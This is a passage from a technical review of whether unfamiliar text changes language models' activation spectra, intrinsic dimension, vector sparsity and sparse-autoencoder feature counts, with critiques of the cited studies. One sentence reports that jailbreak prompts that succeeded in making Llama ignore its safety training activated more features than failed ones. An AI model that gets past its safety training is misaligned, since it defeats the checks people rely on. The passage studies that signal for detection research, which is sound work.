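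To study robustness, Li and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on the Anthropic-HH dialogues. Checkpoints with more pretraining reached a lower loss on held-out Anthropic-HH dialogues but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, a different set of instructions. They also had a higher effective rank, so a flatter spectrum went with greater sensitivity to distribution shift. But longer pretraining changes much else about a model, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

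By contrast, Liu, Paquette and Sous found in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that fine-tuning made activation spectra steeper, and that steeper spectra tended to go with better generalisation. The effect of fine-tuning probably depends on the training method and on which vectors go into the matrix. Because fine-tuning can change the spectrum even when the prompts stay the same, a monitor that compares new prompts with a reference spectrum would need a new reference after each round of fine-tuning.

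## Does unfamiliar text flatten or concentrate representations in pretrained language models?

Results from pretrained language models are mixed. Shuffling the words of a text spreads its token vectors over more dimensions, whereas harder questions concentrate the energy of the last token's vector in fewer coordinates. These findings are compatible because the first concerns a set of vectors and the second concerns a single vector. But most of the experiments also changed the length, vocabulary or difficulty of the text, so they don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity.

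### A common cipher and a rare one

The Caesar-cipher test on Qwen3-4B is the closest pretrained-model equivalent of the regression experiments. Hill and colleagues used 150 prompts for each of two shifts, the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 4. Every prompt stated the shift, listed some example words with their encrypted forms ("uryyb" for "hello", with a shift of 13) and asked the model to decode another word. The model was far less accurate with the rare shift than with the common one. The rare shift also gave larger leading singular values and less consistent singular directions.

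A larger leading singular value, with the others unchanged, makes a spectrum steeper, not flatter. If the singular values change from (10, 5, 1, 1) to (20, 5, 1, 1), the first direction's share of the energy rises from 79 to 94 percent. Hill and colleagues plot the spectra but do not report effective rank or name the layer, so their test is better evidence of unstable directions than of flattening.

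The two sets of prompts also differ in more than familiarity. With a shift of 4, the model can make mistakes by moving letters in the wrong direction, but with a shift of 13, both directions give the same result because 13 is half the alphabet. If the tokenizer splits the rarer cipher text into more pieces, the token matrix also has more rows, which can raise the singular values but not lower them.

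### Shuffled, random and repeated text

The evidence for wider representations is stronger when researchers disrupt ordinary text. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) treated the tokens of one prompt as a cloud of points and estimated its intrinsic dimension at every layer. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a public training corpus with 22 sources, and cut each to its first 1,024 tokens so length could not affect the comparison. Their estimator works like TwoNN but compares the distances to a point's second and fourth nearest neighbours instead of its first and second.

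They divided each text into equal blocks, from 256 tokens in the mildest version to a single token in the most severe, and shuffled the blocks. This destroys grammar and meaning but leaves the words and their frequencies unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, on the order of ten, and smaller blocks made the peak higher. Two other estimators gave the same result, and so did tests on Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

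Shuffling also breaks up common phrases, so the team ran a second test that kept the word order but replaced between 10 and 100 percent of the words in Wikipedia articles with random, unrelated ones. The dimension had already risen at 10 percent and levelled off at around 40 to 60 percent, so it hardly differs between badly corrupted text and complete nonsense.

Skean and colleagues saw a similar effect in December 2024 when they measured the matrix-based entropy of prompts in Pythia 410M. Replacing tokens with random ones raised the entropy, and repeating tokens lowered it. Random words give the token matrix many dissimilar rows, while repeated words give it many similar ones. A prompt that repeats one word hundreds of times is also very unlike ordinary training text, so unfamiliar text can raise or lower the entropy even of a single token matrix. Longer prompts can also reach a higher entropy,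 however familiar the text is.

### Text that the model predicts badly

Intrinsic dimension also varies among texts that nobody has altered, and it goes with how well the model predicts them. The average surprisal of a prompt with N tokens is

−(1/N) Σ ln p(x_i | x₁, …, x_{i−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is the model's prediction loss on the prompt. In all four models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested, texts with higher surprisal had a higher intrinsic dimension, from the early layers onward. In OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7.

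They explain the correlation by how the model turns its final vectors into predictions. A linear readout maps these vectors to logits, the scores for each possible next token, and largely preserves the dimension of the token cloud. For the Llama model, the log dimensions of the final vectors and the logits had a correlation of 0.98. Softmax then converts the logits to probabilities. The dimension of the logits had a correlation of 0.6 with the average entropy of these probabilities. Over a long text, this average entropy is nearly the same as the average surprisal.

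They support the link between dimension and entropy with a toy case in which K tokens can come next and every set of probabilities for them is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K − 0.42.

The entropy is 1.93 for 10 possible tokens and 4.19 for 100, so it rises with the number of dimensions. Real logits need not follow this pattern. Multiplying them all by ten leaves their intrinsic dimension unchanged, because the ratios between distances stay the same, but makes the entropy much lower. The correlation between intrinsic dimension and entropy therefore reflects how trained models behave and doesn't follow from the geometry alone.

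High surprisal is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. A list of random telephone numbers is hard to predict even if the training data contained many such lists. Because the Pile mixes program code, scientific papers and other kinds of text, some of the correlation may come from differences between sources. Computing the correlation separately for each source would show how much.

### Harder questions and sparser vectors

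Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found the opposite pattern in a different object. They examined one vector per prompt, the last token's residual-stream vector at the final layer, and measured how unevenly its energy is distributed over its coordinates. If T_k is the set of the largest k percent of the coordinates of a vector h, by absolute value, then

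Top-k Energy = Σ_{i in T_k} h_i² / Σ_i h_i².

For example, suppose a vector has ten coordinates, one equal to 3 and nine equal to 1. The largest 10 percent is the coordinate equal to 3, which accounts for 9 of the 18 units of energy, so the Top-10% Energy is 0.5. If all ten coordinates were equal, it would be 0.1. Jin and colleagues call a vector with a higher Top-10% Energy sparser, even if none of its coordinates is zero.

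Top-k Energy depends on the coordinate axes, so it is not a spectral measure. The vector (1, 0) has all its energy in one coordinate, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which splits the energy equally. Such a rotation would not change the singular values of a token matrix. Jin and colleagues also report an "effective rank", but under the definition for matrices a single vector would always score 1, because it has only one direction. Their values are below 1, so the quantity is probably the fraction of coordinates that carry the energy.

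They tested several ways of making a task harder, and report results mainly for Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Source of difficulty | Comparison | Result for the last token's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Harder maths | 500 problems in five levels (MATH-500) | Correlation with level stronger than 0.89 for three measures |
| Harder maths | 10,000 problems rated from about 1 to 10 (DeepMath-103K) | Sparser at higher ratings, p < 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
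| More answer options | The same questions with 10, 15 or 20 options | Sparser with each increase, in nearly all of 14 subjects |
| Conflicting context | The same questions with a true or a false context | Top-5% Energy higher by 0.06, Top-10% by 0.05 |
| Longer context | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Sparser, but almost only in the final layers |

The trend is consistent across data sets, but much weaker for individual prompts than it appears from the first row. With 10,000 problems, a p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁹ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. The correlations above 0.89 on MATH-500 are probably for the averages of the five difficulty levels. Jin and colleagues call the effect noisy for single examples, which limits its use as a warning about any one prompt.

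Some of the tests also change more than the difficulty. Adding ten answer options makes the prompt longer and gives the model ten more possible answers. The model uses the last token's final vector to predict the first token of its answer, so if answers to harder maths problems more often start with a formula than with a digit, the vectors could differ for that reason alone.

The conflicting-context test avoids most of these problems because the question stays the same. It also comes closest to distribution shift, since false statements about well-known facts are presumably rarer in training data than true ones. The 0.06 increase in Top-5% Energy is the best evidence that something other than length or answer format can make the vector sparser.

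Despite the paper's title, Jin and colleagues studied difficulty rather than unfamiliarity in their tests on pretrained models, partly because they could not inspect the pretraining data.

They also used Top-k Energy to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching the examples' sparsity to that of the new problem. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 percent of MATH-500, compared with 75.2 percent for Auto-CoT, which selects examples by clustering. The difference is seven problems out of 500 and could easily be due to chance.

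### Does training make vectors denser?

To connect sparsity with familiarity, Jin and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. Each fact links two entities by a relation, and rules generate further facts from existing ones. For example, if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z. Given the first entity and the relation, the model has to predict the second entity. One test set contained facts from the training data, another contained new facts that followed from familiar combinations of rules, and the third was out-of-distribution.

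Their largest model, with 1.34 billion parameters, had these results after 2,500 training steps:

| Test facts | Accuracy | Top-5% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 81% | 29.60% |
| New, familiar combinations | 63% | 29.75% |
| Out-of-distribution | 38% | 30.11% |

Sparsity increases from each row to the next, consistent with the paper's title, but the total increase is about half a percentage point. The effect of conflicting context in Qwen2.5-3B was more than ten times as large. Jin and colleagues conclude that the pattern appears only in sufficiently large and well-trained models, because the three test sets did not all fall in the expected order in the smaller ones. But the out-of-distribution facts had the highest Top-5% Energy in every model they list, by margins as small as 0.08 points. They give no error bars, so it is hard to know whether such margins would appear again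 in another training run.

If the coordinates of a wide vector are independent Gaussian noise, the largest 5 percent of them hold about 27.9 percent of the energy and the largest 10 percent hold about 43.9 percent. A random rotation would bring almost any wide vector to these values. The vectors in this experiment are therefore only slightly sparser than noise.

In a training run of 5,000 steps, the Top-5% Energy of training facts rose from 27.5 percent to about 31.8 percent by step 1,300, while the model learned most of the task. It then fell to 27.8 percent, although accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as a phase in which the model selects useful features, and the fall as one in which it spreads familiar information over many coordinates. The final vectors may well carry information in every coordinate, but Top-k Energy cannot distinguish them from noise.

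Jin and colleagues' figures don't fit well with their explanation that unfamiliar inputs remain sparse because they miss the second phase. Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, Top-5% Energy fell by 0.68 points for the training facts and by 0.73 points for the out-of-distribution facts, so the unfamiliar facts became denser just as quickly. The gap between the two sets already existed at step 1,500 and did not grow, so its cause seems to have acted earlier in training.

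### What the two-phase theory proves

Jin and colleagues also give a theory of the two phases, based on a simplified classifier. They assume that the vector h_i of training example i changes over time according to

dh_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_k K_ik g_k − λh_i + r_i.

Here g_k is the gradient of the loss on example k with respect to its vector, K_ik describes how much learning from example k moves the vector of example i, λ sets the strength of weight decay, and r_i contains the remaining influences. Early in training, the readout weights are small, so the gradients are weak and the term −λh_i shrinks every vector. Later, if some examples stay hard and learning pushes their vectors further along already active coordinates, this growth can outweigh the decay.

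The theorem concerns the average absolute value of the coordinates, (1/d) Σ |h_j|, which depends on a vector's length as well as its sparsity. For example, halving the vector (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) reduces this average from 2 to 1, but the larger coordinate still has 90 percent of the energy. The theorem therefore shows that vectors can shrink and later grow, but not that their energy first concentrates in a few coordinates and then spreads out, which is what the experiment measured.

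The theory also differs from the experimental explanation in what drives the second phase. In the theorem, growth comes from training examples that the model still gets wrong, whereas the experimental explanation is that vectors become denser because the model has mastered its training examples. The theorem covers only training examples, not out-of-distribution ones. Jin and colleagues note that it gives separate conditions for the two phases and does not guarantee that a training run will go through both.

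### Fine-tuned text occupies fewer local dimensions

Another way to study familiarity is to keep the text fixed and change the model. In *Less is More*, Ruppik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model that predicts masked words from the context on both sides, on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues between people. They then compared the model's representations of the same texts before and after fine-tuning.

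For each data set, they sampled 60,000 token vectors from the last layer. They estimated a local dimension for each vector by applying TwoNN to its 128 nearest neighbours in the sample. On MultiWOZ dialogues held out from fine-tuning, the average local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia text, the differences were only 0.08 and 0.1.

If both sets of values were normally distributed with equal spread, a fall of 1.19 would mean that a random token from the original model had a higher local dimension than a random token from the fine-tuned one about 80 percent of the time. For a difference of 0.1, the figure would be 53 percent.

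Fine-tuning RoBERTa on Reddit comments instead changed the Reddit values markedly but the MultiWOZ values hardly at all. The result was slightly different for GPT-2-medium, which predicts the next token as current chatbots do. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia lowered the dimension of Wikipedia text and raised the dimension of the other two data sets.

These results agree with the shuffling experiments in that familiar text occupies fewer dimensions. But exposure alone does not seem to lower the dimension. Ruppik and colleagues also trained a tiny transformer on addition modulo 197, where sums wrap around to 0 at 197. With enough training examples, the model eventually learned to solve new sums, and the local dimension of its training data dropped at about the same time. When it had too few examples, the model memorised them, and the dimension stayed high despite repeated training on them.

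A similar change occurred in a model trained to recognise emotions in dialogue. Its average local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one pass through the data. It then rose to about 8 as the model overfitted, with loss increasing on new dialogues while still falling on the training data. A low local dimension may therefore indicate that the model has found regularities in a kind of text, which is not the same as having seen the text before.

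### Sparse vectors in a wide matrix

Jin and colleagues associate familiar inputs with denser vectors, while the studies of intrinsic dimension associate familiar text with narrower clouds. Both can be true of the same prompt. Consider a prompt with four tokens and four coordinates per token, and let every token vector have an energy of 4. All four combinations of sparsity and effective rank are possible:

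| | Effective rank 1 | Effective rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense vectors | (1, 1, 1, 1) four times | (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| Sparse vectors | (2, 0, 0, 0) four times | (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2) |

Suppose a familiar prompt gives the matrix at the top left and an unfamiliar one gives the matrix at the bottom right. Every vector becomes sparser, with its largest coordinate holding 100 percent of its energy instead of 25 percent. The effective rank still rises from 1 to 4, because each token uses a different coordinate. The two matrices on the right differ only by a rotation and have identical singular values, all equal to 2, so the spectrum doesn't determine whether the individual vectors are sparse.

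Nobody has shown that real prompts behave like this example. Jin and colleagues measured only one token per prompt, so their results don't show whether the other tokens also became sparser or whether different tokens used different coordinates.

The choice of point cloud can even reverse the effect of shuffling. Shuffling raised the dimension of each prompt's own token cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues also formed a single cloud from the last-token vectors of 20-token passages, one from each of the 2,244 texts. Shuffling the passages lowered the dimension of that cloud, as other researchers had found earlier.

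Their explanation is not fully consistent. They argue that last-token clouds have a high dimension, around 40, because unrelated texts share little meaning, but also that shuffling lowers the dimension because the shuffled passages share even less. A simpler explanation may be that the last token of a coherent passage carries information about its context, which differs from text to text in many ways. After shuffling, the model can extract less from the context, so the vectors have fewer ways to differ. Within one prompt, however, a coherent context gives the tokens something in common, and shuffling removes it.

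The layers measured also differ between studies, but this explains less of the disagreement. Intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, whereas sparsity changes mostly in the final ones. However, intrinsic dimension correlates with surprisal all the way to the last layer, where Jin and colleagues made their measurements.

The kind of text probably matters more. Shuffled text contains no particular task and has high surprisal throughout. A difficult maths problem may be ordinary prose with low surprisal until the model has to give the answer. An experiment on one therefore gives little reason to expect the same result on the other.

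### Separating familiarity from the text itself

A fair test would need two bodies of text, A and B, and two models with nearly identical training data. Model 1 would train on A but not B, and model 2 on B but not A. Each text would then be familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other. If m₁(A) is the average of some measure for text A in model 1, and the other averages follow the same notation, the effect of unfamiliarity is

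u = ½ {[m₁(B) − m₁(A)] + [m₂(A) − m₂(B)]}.

Suppose the effective rank in model 1 is 20 for A and 26 for B, while in model 2 it is 22 for A and 24 for B. By the formula, unfamiliarity accounts for ½(6 − 2) = 2 of the difference of 6 in model 1. The other 4 comes from the texts themselves, for example because B has a more varied vocabulary. This calculation assumes that the effects of text, model and familiarity are additive, but it removes the main weakness of comparing two kinds of prompt in one model, where the whole difference of 6 might be attributed to unfamiliarity.

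Ruppik and colleagues came close to this design by fine-tuning one copy of RoBERTa on MultiWOZ and another on Reddit comments. Fine-tuning changed the local dimension mainly for the text each copy had trained on, so their results are the best-controlled evidence that familiar text occupies fewer dimensions. But the results are for token vectors pooled from thousands of texts, and brief fine-tuning may not have the same effect as pretraining.

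To compare the competing findings directly, researchers would have to compute all the measures on the same prompts at every layer, including the effective rank and intrinsic dimension of each token matrix, the Top-k Energy of each token's vector, and the dimension of the cloud of last-token vectors. They should match the prompts for length and answer format, and repeat the Top-k calculation without the few coordinates that are extreme in almost every prompt. With models whose training data is public, such as OLMo, they could also check that the unfamiliar text was absent from that data.

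The prompts should also include easy and hard questions about both bodies of text, so that difficulty varies while familiarity stays the same. If Top-k Energy rose with difficulty in both models but did not depend on which text the model had trained on, Jin and colleagues would have found a sign of difficulty rather than distribution shift.

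## Does unfamiliar text activate more internal features?

Singular directions are computed separately for each prompt, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes all prompts with one fixed set of directions, called features. It learns these features from a model's activations on a large body of text, and many of them respond to a recognisable topic or pattern. If the features suit ordinary text, an unfamiliar prompt should activate more of them, or the autoencoder should reconstruct the prompt's vectors less accurately, or both.

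### A fixed set of overlapping directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two steps. From one token's residual-stream vector x, it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so each entry of z is either 0 or a positive strength. The columns of D are the feature directions. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the active ones, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimises

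‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0, and λ sets the balance between the two.

An autoencoder usually has many more features than the model has dimensions. The one Suresh and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the features can't all be at right angles to one another, as singular directions are.

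For example, suppose a two-dimensional space has the three features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (5, 0) is a multiple of the first feature, and (3, 4) is a multiple of the third. The vector (4, 3) has the same length but combines two features, with a strength of 1.75 for the first and 3.75 for the third. As one-row token matrices, all three vectors have the same spectrum, a single value of 5. A rotation can therefore change the number of active features without changing the spectrum. The count is similar to a comparison with canonical directions in this way, except that the reference directions are built into the autoencoder.

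The number of active features can differ from the number of coordinates that hold a vector's energy. The vector (3, 4) has energy in both coordinates but uses only one feature if that feature points in the same direction. A rise in active features is therefore compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding that harder inputs make the last token's vector sparser.

Top-k autoencoders, used in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), can't show such a rise because they keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Suresh and colleagues used only autoencoders trained with the penalty above.

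### Typos in a model trained on clean text

Suresh and colleagues used a character-level toy model with 8 layers and a width of 512, trained on typo-free stories. They trained an autoencoder for each layer on the model's activations for the same 650 million tokens of text. To make typos, they swapped neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. None of these changes alters a word's length, so the number of tokens stayed the same.

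The number of active features in layer 6 grew almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words. With a typo in every word, the count was nearly 30 percent higher than for clean text.

This figure counts the distinct features active anywhere in a passage, so it doesn't show that each token activates more of them. If three tokens all activate features A and B, the total is two. If they activate A and B, A and C, and B and D, the total is four, although each token still activates two. The 30 percent may partly reflect greater variety among the tokens, which would also tend to raise the effective rank of the token matrix.

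In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) instead counted the active features for each token. The table gives the mean count, with the maximum in brackets.

| Text | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 52.0 (165) | 60.3 (237) |
| Program code | 60.0 (203) | 64.3 (382) |
| Random tokens | 78.9 (419) | 78.3 (3,840) |

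Individual tokens activate more features in less ordinary text, but the counts overlap heavily with those for ordinary text. If the counts were normally distributed, a random code token in GPT-2 would activate more features than a random English token only about 62 percent of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say at one point that Gemma activates fewer features on code than on English, but their figures show the opposite.

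A simple alarm at 500 active features would miss at least 95 percent of random tokens in Gemma and would never go off in GPT-2, though they also suggest it could catch every such failure. Gemma's counts for random tokens have a standard deviation of 93.7. Given that spread and their mean, no more than about 5 percent of the counts can exceed 500, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Shuffled text also activates more features. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary text and counted the active features in Pythia-160M. The increase was largest in layer 9, at 81 extra features, and was smaller when they shuffled longer blocks of words. Shuffling keeps the same words, so unfamiliar spellings can't be the cause. The result agrees with the higher intrinsic dimension that Viswanathan and colleagues found in shuffled prompts.

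### Typos in exam questions

When Suresh and colleagues added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the number of active features in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B rose with the typo rate. Typos in 5 percent of the words lowered the model's accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1 to 74.9 percent.

Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7 to 46.3 percent, but only when 75 percent of the words had typos. It lost more than twice as much on the original exam with typos in 5 percent of the words. They conclude that memorisation doesn't account for the whole effect. Memorisation may still account for much of it, because typos could interfere with the model's recall of memorised questions.

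The feature count on MMLU-CF rose by up to 10.2 percent, but typos also change how Llama splits words into tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which is two. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that models whose tokenizers keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos. If a question has 40 one-token words and typos add a token to 30 of them, it grows from 40 tokens to 70. The extra tokens alone could activate 10 percent more distinct features.

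The study of typographical errors controls for token count by comparing "you / neg" with "y / oung", which is spelled correctly but has the same number of tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) similarly compares moving the token boundaries with adding typos. Counting the active features in both kinds of prompt would show how much of the increase comes from the misspelling.

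Suresh and colleagues also found that prompts that succeeded in getting Llama to ignore its safety training activated more features than prompts that failed.

### The energy score

To combine the two expected signs of an unfamiliar input, Suresh and colleagues define an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σ z_i log((1 − p_i) / p_i).

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, the median error on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, z_i is the strength of feature i and p_i is the share of training examples in which that feature was active. With natural logarithms, a feature active in 10 percent of examples has a weight of 2.2, and one active in 0.1 percent has a weight of 6.9. A feature active in more than half of the examples lowers the score.

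For example, an ordinary token with the median error, a feature with p = 0.1 at strength 3, and a feature with p = 0.2 at strength 1 would score 1 + 6.6 + 1.4 = 9.0. A token with the same two features, an error 1.5 times the median, and a rare feature with p = 0.001 at strength 1 would score 1.5 + 6.6 + 1.4 + 6.9 = 16.4. The rare feature accounts for 6.9 of the 7.4-point increase.

The second term resembles a measure of surprise. If features were independent and every active feature had a strength of 1, the term would equal the negative log-probability of that set of active features, apart from a constant. With real strengths, this interpretation is only approximate. A longer vector can also raise the score by making the same features stronger.

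In the toy model, the mean score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Correctly spelt text in other styles also scored higher, with 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare. Suresh and colleagues intended the score's two terms to have similar scales, but as the formula is written, the first term is about 1 for a typical training example. Almost all of a score near 528 would therefore come from the second term, and the reconstruction error would hardly affect the score.

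The table compares the energy score with two other measures as detectors of typos in the toy model. The values are AUROCs.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score does modestly better than the Mahalanobis distance, which needs no autoencoder. At the lower typo rate the two scores were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07), so combining them might work better than using either alone. A cutoff two standard deviations above the mean for clean text correctly classified 97.7 percent of clean samples and 99.8 percent of those with typos in 80 percent of the words. These results come from a small model trained on a narrow dataset. In Llama, the scores of clean and misspelt stories overlapped more.

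The score can also help to choose training data. Suresh and colleagues sorted misspelt stories into ten equal groups by energy score and fine-tuned a copy of the toy model on each group. On new misspelt text, the models trained on groups above the 70th percentile had a final loss about 3 percent lower than the model trained on the lowest group. The improvement was at most 1.9 percent for groups chosen by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3 percent for those chosen by entropy. The high-scoring stories may have been better training data simply because they contained more disruptive typos, such as words with all their capitals reversed. In Llama the gains were minimal, probably because its training data already contained many typos.

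In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama to make its features for error-filled speech transcripts resemble those for the clean text. Its accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5 to 58.3 percent. But accuracy on the clean text rose almost as much, from 60.0 to 67.9 percent, so most of the gain was probably a general improvement at the task.

### New to the model or new to the autoencoder?

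An autoencoder has its own training distribution, so text that is familiar to the language model can still contain patterns that the autoencoder never had to represent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the training objective favours the most frequent features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that autoencoders trained on broad data miss specialised patterns for this reason, and uses medical text as its example.

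Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, provide the clearest evidence of the problem. They trained an autoencoder on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for English educational web pages. It explained 71.9 percent of the variance in activations for such text but only 45.5 percent for Russian. They then trained a small additional autoencoder, with 1,024 features, to predict what the first had missed on Russian text. Together, the two explained 72.5 percent. When the team replaced Qwen's activations with the reconstructions, its prediction loss on Russian was 4.72 with the first autoencoder alone and 2.06 with both. Qwen itself had not changed, so its activations already contained the missing information.

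They also fine-tuned the original autoencoder on United Nations debates. Afterwards, the ordinary English web text activated 81 features per token instead of 50, and the explained variance fell from 71.9 to 51.5 percent. More active features and a worse reconstruction should indicate unfamiliar text, but here only the autoencoder had changed, while the text and the language model were the same as before.

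A higher number of active features and low explained variance don't always occur together. Chemistry text activated slightly fewer features than general text (47 versus 50), even though the autoencoder explained only 57.1 percent of its variance.

This objection affects Suresh and colleagues' two experiments differently. In the toy setting, typos were new to both the model and the autoencoder, so either network could be producing the extra features. Llama's autoencoder was trained on chatbot conversations, which are far narrower than Llama's own training data, so a high score there may only mean that a prompt is unlike those conversations.

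Suresh and colleagues checked that their results hold for autoencoders with different random starting weights. This matters because those weights can change which features an autoencoder learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that, in one case for Llama 3 8B, autoencoders differing only in their starting weights shared just 30 percent of their features. Suresh and colleagues used the same training data each time, so their check doesn't rule out that the results depend on that data.

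### What the reconstruction error contains

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of an autoencoder's error vector and more than 90 percent of its norm. The part that was not linearly predictable contained fewer features that the autoencoder had yet to learn than the predictable part. A large error is therefore weak evidence that a prompt contains new concepts.

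Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, connect the error to the spectrum. They simplify the error to the energy outside the r strongest directions of the autoencoder's feature set, then split it into the part that would remain even with the best r directions for the new text and the part that arises because the autoencoder's directions differ from those.

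Suppose r = 1 and the autoencoder's strongest direction is the first axis. If unfamiliar text has an energy of 2 along that axis and 8 along the second, the autoencoder misses 8 units. The best direction, the second axis, would miss only 2, so 2 units of the error are unavoidable and misalignment adds the other 6. A flatter spectrum increases the unavoidable error and a rotation of the leading directions increases the misalignment error, so we can't tell from the total error which change occurred.

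Lim and colleagues realigned the feature directions using about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text, keeping the same features active at the same strengths. For GPT-2 on prompts designed to induce false answers, replacing the real activations with the reconstruction changed the model's loss by 0.0406 before realignment and 0.0017 after, so nearly all of the damage had come from directions that suited the old text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the change in loss fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Either most of Llama's error was unavoidable, or the method, which used 64 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, was too limited to remove it.

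Some researchers treat the reconstruction error as a warning about the autoencoder. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes an image system that uses an autoencoder's features to adjust a model's classifications, and stops doing so when the reconstruction is poor.

### Separating the two explanations

Training the autoencoder on text that the language model generates can bring the two training distributions closer. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several models. For Pythia 2.8B, two autoencoders with different starting weights shared 29 percent of their features after training on text the model generated, but 13 percent after training on FLAN, a set of instructions unlike the model's training data. Generated text was no better than web text by this measure, and it may leave out rare material that the model can read but seldom produces.

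The toy model allows a more direct test. Researchers could leave the model unchanged and train a new autoencoder on its activations for equal amounts of clean and misspelt text. The autoencoder would then have been trained on typos, while the model would not. If misspelt text still activated more features, the autoencoder's lack of training on typos could not be the reason. The test would also need a second model trained on misspelt stories, because typos make text more varied and might require more features even in a model trained on them.

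## What else changes the spectrum besides distribution shift?

In the middle layers of many language models, one token's vector, usually the first token's, is so much longer than the others that it alone determines the leading singular value and direction of the token matrix. Its length comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. This vector depends little on how familiar the rest of the prompt is, so it can hide a distribution shift. Prompt length, the choice of layer, coordinates with unusually large variance, and the kind of text can also hide a shift or produce differences that look like one.

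### How one long row sets the spectrum

Take a token matrix with one row of length 100 and fifty rows of length 1. Let L be the squared length of the long row, 10,000, and R the total energy of the others, 50. The first squared singular value, s₁², is the largest sum of squared shadows that the rows can cast on any one direction. In the direction of the long row, that sum is L plus whatever the other rows add, so

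s₁² ≥ L + Σ ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i ≥ L,

where θ_i is the angle between an ordinary row x_i and the long one. The first direction's share of the energy is therefore at least L/(L + R), or 99.5 percent, wherever the other fifty rows point.

The first singular direction also lies close to the long row. If the angle between them is φ, the long row contributes L cos²φ to s₁² and the other rows contribute at most R. Since s₁² is at least L, sin²φ ≤ R/L = 0.005, so φ is at most about 4 degrees.

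The table gives the effective rank for two extreme arrangements of the ordinary rows, both at right angles to the long row.

| The fifty ordinary rows | Without the long row | With the long row | With the long row, from unsquared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All perpendicular to one another | 50 | 1.05 | 7.0 |
| All identical | 1 | 1.03 | 1.28 |

If the ordinary tokens in an unfamiliar prompt were mutually perpendicular instead of identical, their own effective rank would be 49 higher, but that of the whole matrix would be only 0.02 higher. The definition based on unsquared singular values is less sensitive to the long row, but even under that definition, the effective rank of the whole matrix would rise by less than 6.

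Dropping the long row or scaling every row to length 1 solves the problem and gives an effective rank of 50 or 51. Centring does not, because the mean row contains only 1/51 of the long row. In the perpendicular case, the effective rank is still 1.05 after centring.

### Attention sinks and the dip in the middle layers

An attention head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, and these weights must add up to 1. When none of those tokens is relevant, the weight often goes to the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) connected these sinks to a dip in the entropy of token matrices that Skean and colleagues had observed in middle layers.

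In one experiment, six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters processed about 7,500 school mathematics problems. In the layers where the first token's vector became extremely long, the entropy of the token matrix fell and most heads began to use the first token as a sink. Layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models.

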